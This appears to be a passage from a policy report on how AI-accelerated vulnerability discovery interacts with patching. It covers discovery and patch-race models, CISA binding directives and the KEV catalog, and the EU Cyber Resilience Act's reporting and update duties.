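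Simple fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, has an *α* between 2 and 4. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* estimates *C* at 85.5 from an 18-day test of FFmpeg, a video program. With *α* at 3, the formula implies that fuzzing can find at most about 43 flaws, 36 of them within those 18 days. Groups of people in bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have an *α* of about 0.4 and a *C* of about 6. The formula implies that they find about 100 flaws in the first year and 400 within ten years, when they are still finding one every two weeks.

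A fuzzer that runs ten times faster finds the same 43 flaws sooner, perhaps before the software goes on sale. A group with human-like skill that works ten times faster does ten years of searching in one year, so it finds about 400 flaws instead of 100. Lohn and Jackson therefore welcome faster tools but worry about more creative ones, which could keep finding flaws for defenders to repair and attackers to use.

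One model measures flaws found and the other measures machines exposed, but a rough calculation can connect them. Searching ten times faster with human-like skill would reveal about four times as many flaws per year. Installing patches five times faster would cut the exposure from each flaw on day 100 to about a quarter. The two effects would roughly cancel, so owners would need the faster installation just to keep total exposure from known flaws from rising.

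This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts every discovery as a new danger. If a criminal or spy would have found the flaw anyway and used it in secret, defenders benefit from finding it. The case against faster discovery is strongest for flaws that attackers would not have found for years.

The effect of faster discovery also depends on the supply of flaws. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no real program contains an infinite number of them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats hidden flaws as a pool that developers refill with new code. In this model, faster searching eventually drains the pool if developers stop adding flaws. Otherwise, it produces a surge of findings, after which the rate of discovery depends on how many new flaws developers introduce.

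Even a temporary surge in findings can overwhelm repair staff. Suppose a company receives 100 relevant findings a month and can repair 120. If AI triples the findings to 300, the backlog grows by 180 a month. In Faghani's model, the overload also makes staff worse at ranking the findings, so dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. The CSET model omits this problem because it represents only one flaw at a time.

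Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery running at eight times its normal speed. Doubling repair capacity lowered a score for compromised systems, weighted by importance, to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems lowered it only to 0.83, and doing both lowered it to 0.62. Faster repair therefore helped more than weaker connections in this simulation, although the paper's abstract suggests that weakening connections can work better. Because all the inputs are artificial, the simulation can illustrate how overload spreads but not how large the effect is in real companies.

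Nobody has yet shown which of these patterns AI discovery follows. The number of candidate flaws in Anthropic's open-source program rose by about 65 percent between May and November 2026, but the later count includes flaws found by other models, so the increase does not show whether undiscovered flaws are running out.

### What has changed since the CSET model

Exploit writing has changed the most. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that the time to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents first took control of a real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. For flaws that attackers choose to pursue, the table's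 rows for instant exploits are now closer to reality than its baseline. But attackers still use only a small fraction of published flaws, so those rows overstate how many flaws are dangerous.

Some owners now install urgent patches much faster than in the old data. Qualys found that 35 percent of instances were still open after 28 days, which would imply a half-life of about 18 days instead of 100 if installation followed the model's exponential curve. But Qualys counted only flaws that attackers were known to use, at organizations that pay for scanning. These organizations have already made most of the fivefold improvement for their most urgent patches, so most of their remaining gains would come from the neglected machines.

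The data on patch writing may now be too optimistic. The model counts time from disclosure, when most flaws used to have a patch ready. Anthropic's program has since left maintainers with thousands of reported flaws that have no known patch. If attackers find the same flaws with their own AI, they can exploit them before disclosure, a period the model doesn't cover.

### What newer models find

Landolt and colleagues model the race as a game played in weekly rounds. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Owners then install it over nine weeks. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backward from it. In the model, AI raises each side's weekly chance of completing its current step but does not speed up installation.

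In the model's estimates, better AI can let an attacker produce an exploit before the defender ships a patch. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks on average, and an attacker working without the patch needs 39 weeks to produce an exploit. With Claude Mythos Preview, the defender takes about 10 weeks and the attacker about 7. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed the defender's overall losses. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first lowered the frequency to 0.26.

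Among the AI skills in the game, patch testing and patch writing had the most influence on the defender's results. That comparison did not include installation speed, so it does not necessarily contradict the CSET ranking. In a separate analysis that varied installation speed, attackers stopped using shipped patches as a guide once owners installed them within roughly two weeks. The weekly chances are weak evidence because the researchers obtained them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and judge benchmark results.

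Cosandal and colleagues make the clearest case for faster discovery. In their model, attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders know about it, and each attacker attracts others. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear).

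In the baseline, attacker growth is 0.15, discovery is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Both defense rates exceed attacker growth, and the model predicts 34 exploits per flaw. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, attacker growth rises to 0.55 and spare patching capacity to 1.20, but discovery reaches only 0.50. Discovery is now too slow, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. Each flaw still suffers a finite number of attacks, but a few stay hidden for so long and attract so many attacks that the average has no limit. In a version of the model where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite.

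The shift in the bottleneck from patching to discovery assumes that new flaws keep arriving at a rate of 0.8. If AI-written software doubled that rate to 1.6, spare patching capacity would be 0.4 (2.0 − 1.6), and patching would be the slower step again. Cosandal and colleagues treat writing and installing a patch as a single step, so their model shows that discovery can become the limit, but not how discovery compares with installation alone. They find that, for a fixed budget, the best result comes when discovery and spare patching capacity are equal, so a defender gains most by improving whichever is slower.

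Yun and colleagues similarly conclude that when AI speeds up both attack and defense, faster patching limits the rise in successful exploits but does not prevent it. When attacks, patching and the arrival of flaws all sped up fourfold, the typical backlog stayed the same, but successful exploits also rose fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When defenders did not speed up, exploits rose to 13.23.

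### When faster AI would be the better route

The CSET ranking compares steps in the chain, not policies. Lohn and Jackson count better patch testing as help with installation, since administrators delay largely because they fear a faulty update. If AI could test a patch on an owner's systems, install it and reverse it when something broke, AI progress could deliver much of the gain the model shows from faster installation. Frontier AI might then be the fastest way to shorten installation, which is the slowest step.

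Some evidence suggests that automation could help manage repairs. Yun and colleagues replayed the open-source records with a learning algorithm that set the amount of repair effort at each moment. It cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90 percent on the same overall budget. The algorithm penalizes each change in effort, but it still relies on moving effort between quiet and busy periods, which may be hard for volunteer maintainers and small IT departments.

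Better discovery would also deserve priority where attackers already know about a flaw that defenders have not found, because no deadline or subsidy can make an owner install a patch for it. Much of the dispute depends on how often this happens, which the CSET model cannot estimate because it starts only when a flaw becomes public.

AI that tests and installs patches would help less on machines whose owners never turn it on. In the simplified example, where 10 percent of machines never receive the patch, even installing it instantly on all the others would leave 7.5 percent of machines exposed on day 100.

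## Do binding patch deadlines speed up patching?

Binding deadlines are meant for owners who would otherwise put off installing a patch. In the United States, CISA orders federal civilian agencies to meet such deadlines. For two years after the first order, agencies repaired critical flaws on their internet-facing systems much faster than before. Government scans confirmed the improvement but don't isolate the order's effect. The evidence for machines inside agency networks is weaker because much of it comes from the agencies themselves.

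### Who has to comply

Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives and requires agencies to obey them, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. CISA tracked compliance at 99 agencies in 2020, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

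Agencies that miss a deadline have faced little punishment. BOD 22-01, issued in 2021, required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize late repairs, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. When Congress created the directives in 2014, a Senate committee expected the White House budget office to keep enforcing security rules through its control of agency budgets. In FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019), a congressional staffer said that GAO's review might prompt Congress to revise the law, but that any bill would face disputes over jurisdiction.

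### From 30 days to three

Before 2015, federal agencies had no fixed time in which to repair critical flaws. Four orders have since set limits.

| Order | Flaws covered | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (May 2015) | Critical flaws that government scans found on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
| BOD 19-02 (April 2019) | Critical and high-severity flaws found in the same way | 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high |
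| BOD 22-01 (November 2021) | Flaws in the KEV catalog, on internal systems as well | One to three weeks, or six months for older flaws |
| BOD 26-04 (June 2026) | All publicly cataloged flaws, sorted by risk | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade |

The department can also issue an emergency directive against a substantial threat. GAO counted only one issued by November 2019, on tampering with internet address records. Under BOD 22-01, CISA could add a flaw to a standing list, with a due date, instead of issuing a separate emergency directive for it, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive Aimed at Reducing the Significant Risk* (2021).

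That list is the KEV catalog. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a public ID number, attackers have used it, and a remedy exists, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. The catalog was an attempt to shorten the queue of flaws to patch. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) counted 10,342 new flaws of critical or high severity in a single year, about 28 a day, while the catalog started with 290. BOD 22-01 ranked flaws by whether anyone was using them, rather than by how much damage they could do in theory, as earlier orders had.

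The weakness of BOD 22-01 was that it treated all listed flaws much alike, whether the affected machine faced the internet or sat in a locked-down network. BOD 26-04 replaced both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, and it sorts flaws more finely. CISA cited AI as part of its reason for the shortest deadlines, in line with the executive order of 2 June.

### How the 2026 limits work

An agency must answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine. The definitions below follow *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University.

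- **Public exposure:** Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV status:** Does CISA's catalog list the flaw?
- **Automation:** Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Control:** Does a successful attack give total control of the software or reveal everything on the system? Anything less counts as partial control.

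The answers produce 16 combinations. "Check" means that the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| Machine and attack | Unlisted, partial control | Unlisted, total control | Listed, partial control | Listed, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
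| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + check |

Any flaw with at least three "yes" answers has a three-day limit. A listed flaw never gets more than 14 days. If the machine is not exposed, an unlisted flaw that attackers cannot exploit automatically can wait for the next major upgrade, even if it would give an attacker total control.

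A flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft, a program that organizations use to manage staff and finances, shows how the table works. The flaw let an attacker take over the system remotely without logging in. Attackers were already using it when Oracle released the patch on Wednesday, 10 June 2026, and CISA listed the flaw on Friday, 12 June, according to the security newsletter ENKVA.

Suppose an agency ran PeopleSoft on an internet-facing server. On Wednesday, the answers on exposure and control were "yes", but CISA had not yet listed the flaw. The table would give the agency three days to patch if attackers could automate the attack and 14 if they could not. When CISA listed the flaw on Friday, a third answer became "yes", and the limit became three days with a check for intruders, whether or not attackers could automate the attack. If outsiders could not reach the server, the limit after listing would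 be three days with a check if attackers could automate the attack, and 14 days if they could not.

CISA set the actual due date at Monday, 15 June, although the new table did not yet bind agencies. The limits run in calendar days (Carpenter, 2026, *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*), so agencies had to do this work over a weekend. According to the patching company Automox, the clock starts when CISA lists a flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first. An agency can sometimes gain time by taking a machine off the internet, because the limit depends partly on whether the machine is exposed.

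CISA requires the check because, as it told reporters, "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor" (The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*). Its guidance sets out what an agency should do in the 72 hours after a vulnerability is listed, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). The agency should determine within two hours whether the rule applies. During the first day, it should copy data that would be lost when a machine is switched off, then install the patch and begin to contain any intrusion. It should spend the second day looking for unauthorized access and the third writing up its findings and deciding whether to escalate.

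Agencies had to start revising their policies immediately and update their procedures within 60 days. The time limits become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, so nobody can measure compliance with them yet. The evidence on deadlines comes from the earlier orders.

### What happened under the first deadline

Under BOD 15-01, government scanners checked agencies' internet-facing systems, so the results did not rely on self-reporting. GAO published four years of these results, with each year starting on 21 May.

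| Critical flaws | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed within 30 days | 58% | 87% | 85% | 61% |
| Median days to close | 16 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Average days to close | 53 | 18 | 13 | 34 |

In the 12 agencies GAO randomly selected for closer study, the share of vulnerabilities closed on time rose from 61 percent in the first year to 90 percent in the second. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) partly credited the order, which had set clear expectations where none had existed.

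That explanation is plausible, but the design is weak. All four years in the table fall after the order, so there is no earlier data to compare them with. There is also no comparison group of similar organizations without a deadline. DHS also sent each agency a weekly report listing its flaws and how to fix them, which may have helped even without a time limit. The figures are best read as the combined result of the scanning, the reports and the order.

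DHS blamed the fourth-year decline on a 35-day government shutdown. The deadline stayed in force, but many of the people who repaired flaws were sent home. A rough calculation suggests that this explains much of the fall, though perhaps not all. A flaw's 30-day limit overlapped the shutdown if scanners found the flaw during those 35 days or in the 30 days before them, a total of 65 days, or 18 percent of the year. If agencies had missed all of those limits and met 85 percent of the rest, the yearly figure would have been 70 percent, still above the actual 61. A backlog after the shutdown could explain the remaining difference.

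### When agencies report on themselves

Scanners on the public internet cannot detect machines inside an agency's network. GAO found that for three of the five orders it reviewed, CISA had relied on the agencies' own reports because it had no automated way to look inside their networks and lacked the staff to check by hand.

One of those orders, BOD 16-02, gave agencies 45 days from September 2016 to protect firewalls and other network equipment against newly revealed hacking tools. After six months, they had dealt with about half of the affected devices. CISA recorded the work as complete in October 2018, about two years late, with more than 11,000 devices secured. The work was slow partly because agencies had to replace a lot of equipment that manufacturers no longer supported.

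GAO's findings on 12 agencies give reason to doubt even that late finish. Five agencies reported full protection within 45 days and five finished later, but two could not demonstrate that they had met the requirements. Those two may have protected their devices and only kept poor records, but without evidence from them, CISA's report that every agency had finished is unverified.

GAO asked for independent checks, and later recorded that CISA had adopted a process in April 2021 for verifying selected reports according to risk. BOD 26-04 goes further by requiring agencies to automate their reporting on KEV flaws, keep their systems open to CISA's scans, tag the machines that outsiders can reach, and confirm their list of internet addresses every quarter. Automated reports are harder to get wrong than a manager's statement, but they still miss any machine the agency has forgotten it owns.

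### Do listed flaws get fixed sooner?

The KEV catalog offers another way to study deadlines, because anyone can read it but only federal agencies must meet its due dates. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security, used this difference in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). It analyzed data on 1.4 million organizations worldwide, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*.

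Organizations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on CISA's list, 3.5 times faster than for an unlisted one, The Record reported. The median for unlisted flaws was 621 days, according to The Register. Most of these organizations were under no order to patch, so the gap cannot measure the effect of a binding deadline. At most it measures the effect of the list as a source of information, and it probably overstates that effect, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, which attract news coverage and vendors' warnings anyway. Flaws used in ransomware, which get the most attention, were fixed 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws.

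Bitsight's breakdown by severity removes part of this bias. Organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted critical flaws, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. If the catalog alone prompted organizations to act, it should have sped up repairs of medium-severity flaws too. Organizations apparently still looked at the severity score first, a habit the catalog was meant to change.

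The ratio could also rise because a team with fixed hours shifts time from unlisted flaws to listed ones. Listed flaws would then get fixed sooner and unlisted ones later, and both changes would raise the ratio. The shift may be worthwhile, since attackers use only a small share of all flaws, but the ratio would exaggerate the gain.

Bitsight's comparison of federal agencies with other organizations comes closer to measuring the effect of the order itself. Agencies were 63 percent more likely to fix a listed flaw by CISA's date than other organizations, about 40 percent of which did so, according to Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*. If that means the agencies' rate was 1.63 times as high, they met the date about 65 percent of the time and still missed roughly a third of their deadlines.

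However, agencies also have free scans and auditors to set them apart from other organizations, so the 63 percent figure doesn't show how much of their lead is due to the order. To isolate the order's effect, a researcher would also have to compare the two groups on flaws that no order covers. Suppose, as an invented example, that agencies fixed 55 percent of those flaws within the same time and other organizations fixed 35 percent. Agencies would then lead by 20 points without any deadline, and the order could explain only five points of their 25-point lead on listed flaws. If the two groups did equally well on the flaws that no order covers, the order could explain the whole lead.

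The GAO and Bitsight figures make it likely that binding deadlines speed up patching, since agencies improved after the first order and later outperformed organizations without one. The figures do not reliably show how large the effect is. They also cover only deadlines of one week or more, so they are weak evidence about a three-day deadline.

### Can agencies patch in three days?

CISA thinks binding deadlines speed up patching. Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because agencies could meet it, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. At one large agency that CISA analyzed, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, and over 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Butera expects these deferrals to free staff time for urgent repairs.

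Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). CISA listed around 200 of the flaws cataloged in 2026 by mid-November, which is a small share but still at least four a week. No agency runs all the affected products and not every listing has a three-day limit, but a large department could have to patch urgently several times a month, with testing and an outage each time.

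Agencies' record under BOD 15-01 gives a rough idea of how far they are from patching within three days. In their best years, they took a median of six days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system. If repairs followed the exponential curve of the CSET model, about 29 percent were finished within three days. The same curve predicts 97 percent within 30 days, but the actual figure was 85 to 87 percent, so the slowest repairs took much longer than the curve implies. Agencies had a month at the time and little reason to hurry, so they may well do better under a shorter deadline. But many would have to change how they approve updates, and Carpenter expects particular trouble where a committee must sign off on each change.

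Other organizations are slower still. A Qualys study of 10,000 organizations found 63 percent of critical KEV flaws still open seven days after disclosure, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The law firm Wiley called CISA's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. However, agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch can contact CISA about it, according to CISA's answers to common questions.

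A deadline that agencies often miss can still be useful. If a three-day limit cut the median patch time from six days to four, it would shorten the median exposure window by a third, even though most patches were late. But if agencies routinely miss deadlines without penalty, managers may come to treat them as a formality.

### What agencies need from CISA

The new table depends on CISA, which has promised to publish answers to three of the four questions for each flaw, leaving agencies to assess only exposure. On the day of the order, however, CISA's ratings for automation and control covered just 45.8 percent of cataloged flaws, Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Agencies would have to judge the rest themselves or buy the answers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells them, so he has an interest in pointing out the gap, but Carpenter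 described the same shortage. Carpenter added that few if any commercial scanners could sort flaws by the new method, and that the government's main vulnerability database was due to include the missing ratings from 17 June.

CISA has also offered to help agencies check for intruders, which Butera conceded would be new to some of them. This is skilled work on a tight schedule, and CISA lost nearly a third of its staff before it began to rehire. An earlier program suggests that the work may fall behind if there are too few people to do it. A 2018 order required CISA's parent department to assess 142 of the government's most important systems a year. The department completed 61 in fiscal 2018 and 73 in 2019. CISA later merged several types of assessment, hired more staff, and planned to spread the work over three years.

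### Flaws that a patch deadline misses

The Qualys study put the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attacks typically began before the point from which defenders start counting. PeopleSoft was such a case. According to Wiley, the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch yet. Until a patch exists, an agency can disconnect the machine or restrict access to it. If an attack has already happened, checking for intruders may matter more than patching quickly.

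The table also treats a flaw as unexploited until CISA learns of an attack and lists the flaw. Garrity says VulnCheck's own list often has evidence of exploitation days or months earlier, and sometimes years earlier. The delay matters most for flaws that attackers cannot automate. If such a flaw gives total control of an exposed machine, listing cuts the deadline from 14 days to three. On an unexposed machine, a flaw that could have waited for the next upgrade must be fixed within 14 days once it is listed.

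The table also rates each flaw separately, although intruders combine them. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objected in SecurityWeek that it does not account for whether a machine lies on the path to powerful administrator accounts. An intruder might enter through a minor flaw in a web server, then use a second flaw to take full control of an internal machine. If the second flaw is unlisted and attackers cannot automate it, the agency may leave it until the next upgrade. The Linux exploits that OpenAI's model produced in bulk use this second kind of flaw, since they work only for someone who already has some access. As such exploits become easier to produce, deferring fixes for internal flaws becomes riskier. Greene's remedy is to reduce the number of accounts with wide powers, so that a single break-in gives an intruder less access.

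### Beyond the federal agencies

CISA urges states, cities, utilities and companies to follow the same method, and many already use its catalog to decide what to patch first. Garrity pointed to similar guidance in India and Britain. But voluntary use has clear limits. In Bitsight's data, more than 60 percent of repairs of listed flaws came after CISA's deadline, and Verizon found that organizations fully repaired a smaller share of listed flaws in 2025 than the year before. Wiley also sees a risk that people will mistake the three-day limit for a standard every company must meet.

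The order affects contractors because it requires contract reviews, and Wiley expects the new limits to appear in future contracts. The requirements are firmest for cloud suppliers, which generally need certification from FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for the government, to sell to federal agencies. FedRAMP (2022) had already issued guidance on BOD 22-01 to suppliers. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that new rules for finding and repairing flaws would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, the same day as the agencies' limits, instead of in June 2027 as planned. Suppliers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and all agencies are notified of the plan. After that date, FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

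FedRAMP's version is stricter than CISA's in that suppliers must assume attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. In CISA's table, that assumption would cut the limit for an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine from 60 days to 14, or from 14 to three if the flaw gives total control. FedRAMP's version is looser in that suppliers may block the attack by other means instead of installing the patch, and may exceed the KEV limits for valid technical reasons. A supplier that ignores the rules risks losing its federal customers, a penalty that agencies under BOD 22-01 don't face.

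## What do product rules such as the EU Cyber Resilience Act change?

Product rules put duties on whoever makes a machine or its software, while patch deadlines apply to the machine's owner, and CISA can impose those deadlines on only about a hundred agencies. The main example of a product rule is Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Since 11 September 2026 it has required makers to report flaws that attackers are already using. From 11 December 2027 makers must also provide free security fixes for years after a sale, and consumer products will have to install them automatically unless the user opts out.

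### Which products and which dates

The Act covers hardware and software expected to connect directly or indirectly to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. The Act also covers a maker's online service if the product needs it to work, such as the server that lets a phone app control a thermostat. Other cloud services fall under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organizations. The Act excludes products made only for defense, as well as medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, because other EU laws cover the security of those three groups.

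Makers based outside the EU cannot avoid the rules by selling through an importer, because importers may bring in only products that comply.

| Duty | Applies from | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents, and warn users | 11 September 2026 | All products in scope, including those sold earlier |
| Sell without known exploitable flaws, update automatically by default, fix flaws for free, carry the CE mark | 11 December 2027 | Units first supplied from that date, and older products that someone substantially modifies |

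The second row depends on when a maker first supplies an individual unit in the EU, not on when it launched the model. A 2025-model router must comply if the maker first supplies it in 2028, but an identical router that the maker delivered to a shop in November 2027 does not have to.

### What makers will owe their customers

The Act requires each unit of a product to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it is supplied, meaning flaws that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. A maker therefore cannot ship a unit with older software if it has since released a security patch.

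AI tools will make this duty heavier by finding flaws that were previously unknown. A maker that receives 50 confirmed findings from an AI tool will have to repair the exploitable ones before it supplies more units. This could tempt makers not to look for flaws. The Act partly counters that by requiring them to test their products regularly, publish a contact address for outside researchers and follow a policy for handling their reports.

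After the sale, the maker must repair flaws "without delay" and provide the updates free of charge, with an exception for products tailor-made for a business customer. Unlike CISA's directive, the Act sets no deadline in days. The duty lasts for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products that people keep longer, such as routers and operating systems, should have longer support periods. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends, which gives them some of the security information they have lacked.

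Makers must turn on automatic updates by default where appropriate, and give users an easy way to turn them off or postpone them. Makers must also issue security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, which should make updates less likely to break something.

The CE mark, already used on toys and electrical goods, will be the maker's declaration that a product meets these rules. Makers can assess most products themselves, but firewalls and some other security products need an outside assessor. National authorities can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Breaking the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU directive can require a company to compensate people harmed by missing updates.

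### Following one exploited flaw

Suppose a Dutch company sells a home router in the Netherlands, Germany and France. On Monday 11 January 2027, a customer reports strange traffic. The company's engineers investigate, and by 9 a.m. on Tuesday they are reasonably certain that a criminal has used a flaw in the router's login page. Under the Commission guidance described in Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), the reporting deadline is counted from that point, not from the customer's first complaint. The company must still make its initial assessment as soon as possible.

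| Latest time | What the company must send |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 13 January, 9 a.m. (24 hours) | An early warning that lists the countries where it sells the router |
| Friday 15 January, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any steps that the company has taken or that users can take |
| Monday 8 February (14 days after a fix, if the patch comes out on 25 January) | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the patch, and any information about the attacker |

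The company files each report with the Dutch national incident response team, because it makes its security decisions in the Netherlands. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives the report at the same time, and the Dutch team forwards it to the German and French teams. The company must also inform affected users. If it is slow to do so, the national teams may warn them directly.

The reporting duty does not cover flaws that researchers have found but no attacker has used. It therefore excludes most of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's program has found, even those that have no patch.

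The reporting rules also don't force anyone to write a patch. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, so if the Dutch company never fixes the router, that deadline never arrives. The company will still have warned the authorities and its users, who can at least unplug the device. The duty to repair begins in December 2027 and will not cover routers the company supplied before then.

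### The reporting platform's first months

Makers file their reports through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA built and runs. It opened on 11 September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The European Commission had promised the platform by that date on its *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

In the first version, a company had to type each notification into an English-language web form because its software could not send reports automatically. Voluntary reports of flaws and near misses were left for a later phase. Help Net Security noted that a company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. The right choice can be unclear because it depends on where the company mostly makes its decisions about product security. For most companies this would be an engineering site rather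 than the head office, according to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), which found no official criteria for deciding.

ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page. The page has manuals and guidance but no count of reports, so it shows that the platform runs but not whether it protects anyone. The Act gives ENISA until 11 September 2028 to send a group of EU and national officials its first report on trends in the notifications. The Commission has until the same day to report to the European Parliament and the Council on how well the platform works.

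The EU may change how companies file reports before then. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law that includes a single entry point for incident reports under several laws. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, ENISA would build the entry point on the existing platform and run a pilot first. The law firm Taylor Wessing counts the Cyber Resilience Act among the reporting regimes affected, but Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists five other laws. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked lawmakers to make sure the entry point covered the Act.

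National governments reached a common position on the proposal on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must also agree before it becomes law, so the current deadlines still apply. The proposed entry point would change where reports are submitted, but not the duty to sell products that receive updates.

### Why a default can reach people whom a deadline cannot

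If a million households own the same router and installing a patch by hand takes ten minutes, each patch would take them about 167,000 hours in total. Most will never install it, partly because a hijacked router mainly harms other people. The maker can build an automatic update system once, then test and release each patch for everyone. Economists would make the maker responsible because it is the "least cost avoider."

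When automatic updates are on by default, a router whose owner ignores it still gets patched instead of staying exposed.

An early measurement of the effect, *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009), used Google's server logs to see how quickly people moved to a new browser version. The last column below converts its results into the time half of users would take to update, assuming the CSET model's exponential curve.

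| Browser | How the update arrived | On the new version after 21 days | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently in the background | 97% | 4 days |
| Firefox | Automatically, with a prompt to the user | 85% | 8 days |
| Safari | Through the operating system's update tool | 53% | 19 days |
| Opera | By a manual reinstallation | 24% | 53 days |

The fivefold speedup in the CSET model would reduce the half-life from 100 days to 20. Chrome and Firefox had half-lives well below that. The browser comparison was observational, so people who chose Opera may have differed from those who chose Chrome. Some Safari users also needed a newer operating system before they could update. Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome. The logs covered only browsers in active use, so they missed neglected machines.

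*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa and colleagues, 2015), a larger study with different data, followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs on 8.4 million computers. When exploits appeared, the median share of vulnerable machines with the patch was at most 14 percent. Consistent with the smaller study, programs that updated automatically had significantly shorter median patching times. These programs also differed in other ways, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

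Automatic updates could help most on machines that would otherwise never be patched, which limit what every other policy can achieve. In the earlier simplified example, 10 percent of machines never received the patch, so 10 percent were still exposed after a year even when the other owners patched five times faster. If automatic updates reached eight in ten of these neglected machines, exposure after a year would fall to 2 percent. The eight-in-ten figure is invented, and the real share depends on how many of these machines are online and able to update, and on how many owners opt out.

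### Where the default stops

The Act does not require automatic updates for products whose users would not reasonably expect them, including those meant for professional computer networks, "especially in critical and industrial environments". An update that restarts a controller at the wrong moment could stop a factory or a water pump, and a faulty or hijacked update would reach many sites at once.

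The exemption is sensible, but it covers many of the organizations whose slow patching Verizon measured. For them, the main benefit of the Act is that they should get patches for longer, free and without unwanted new features. The Act doesn't require them to install those patches.

The new rules reach homes only as people replace their devices. If routers last ten years and households replace a tenth of them each year, only 10 percent of routers in use would fall under the rules after one year, and the share would not reach half until December 2032. The Act does not require makers to add automatic updates to older models, though they may do so because it is often cheaper to maintain one system for all customers.

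### Costs, benefits and readiness

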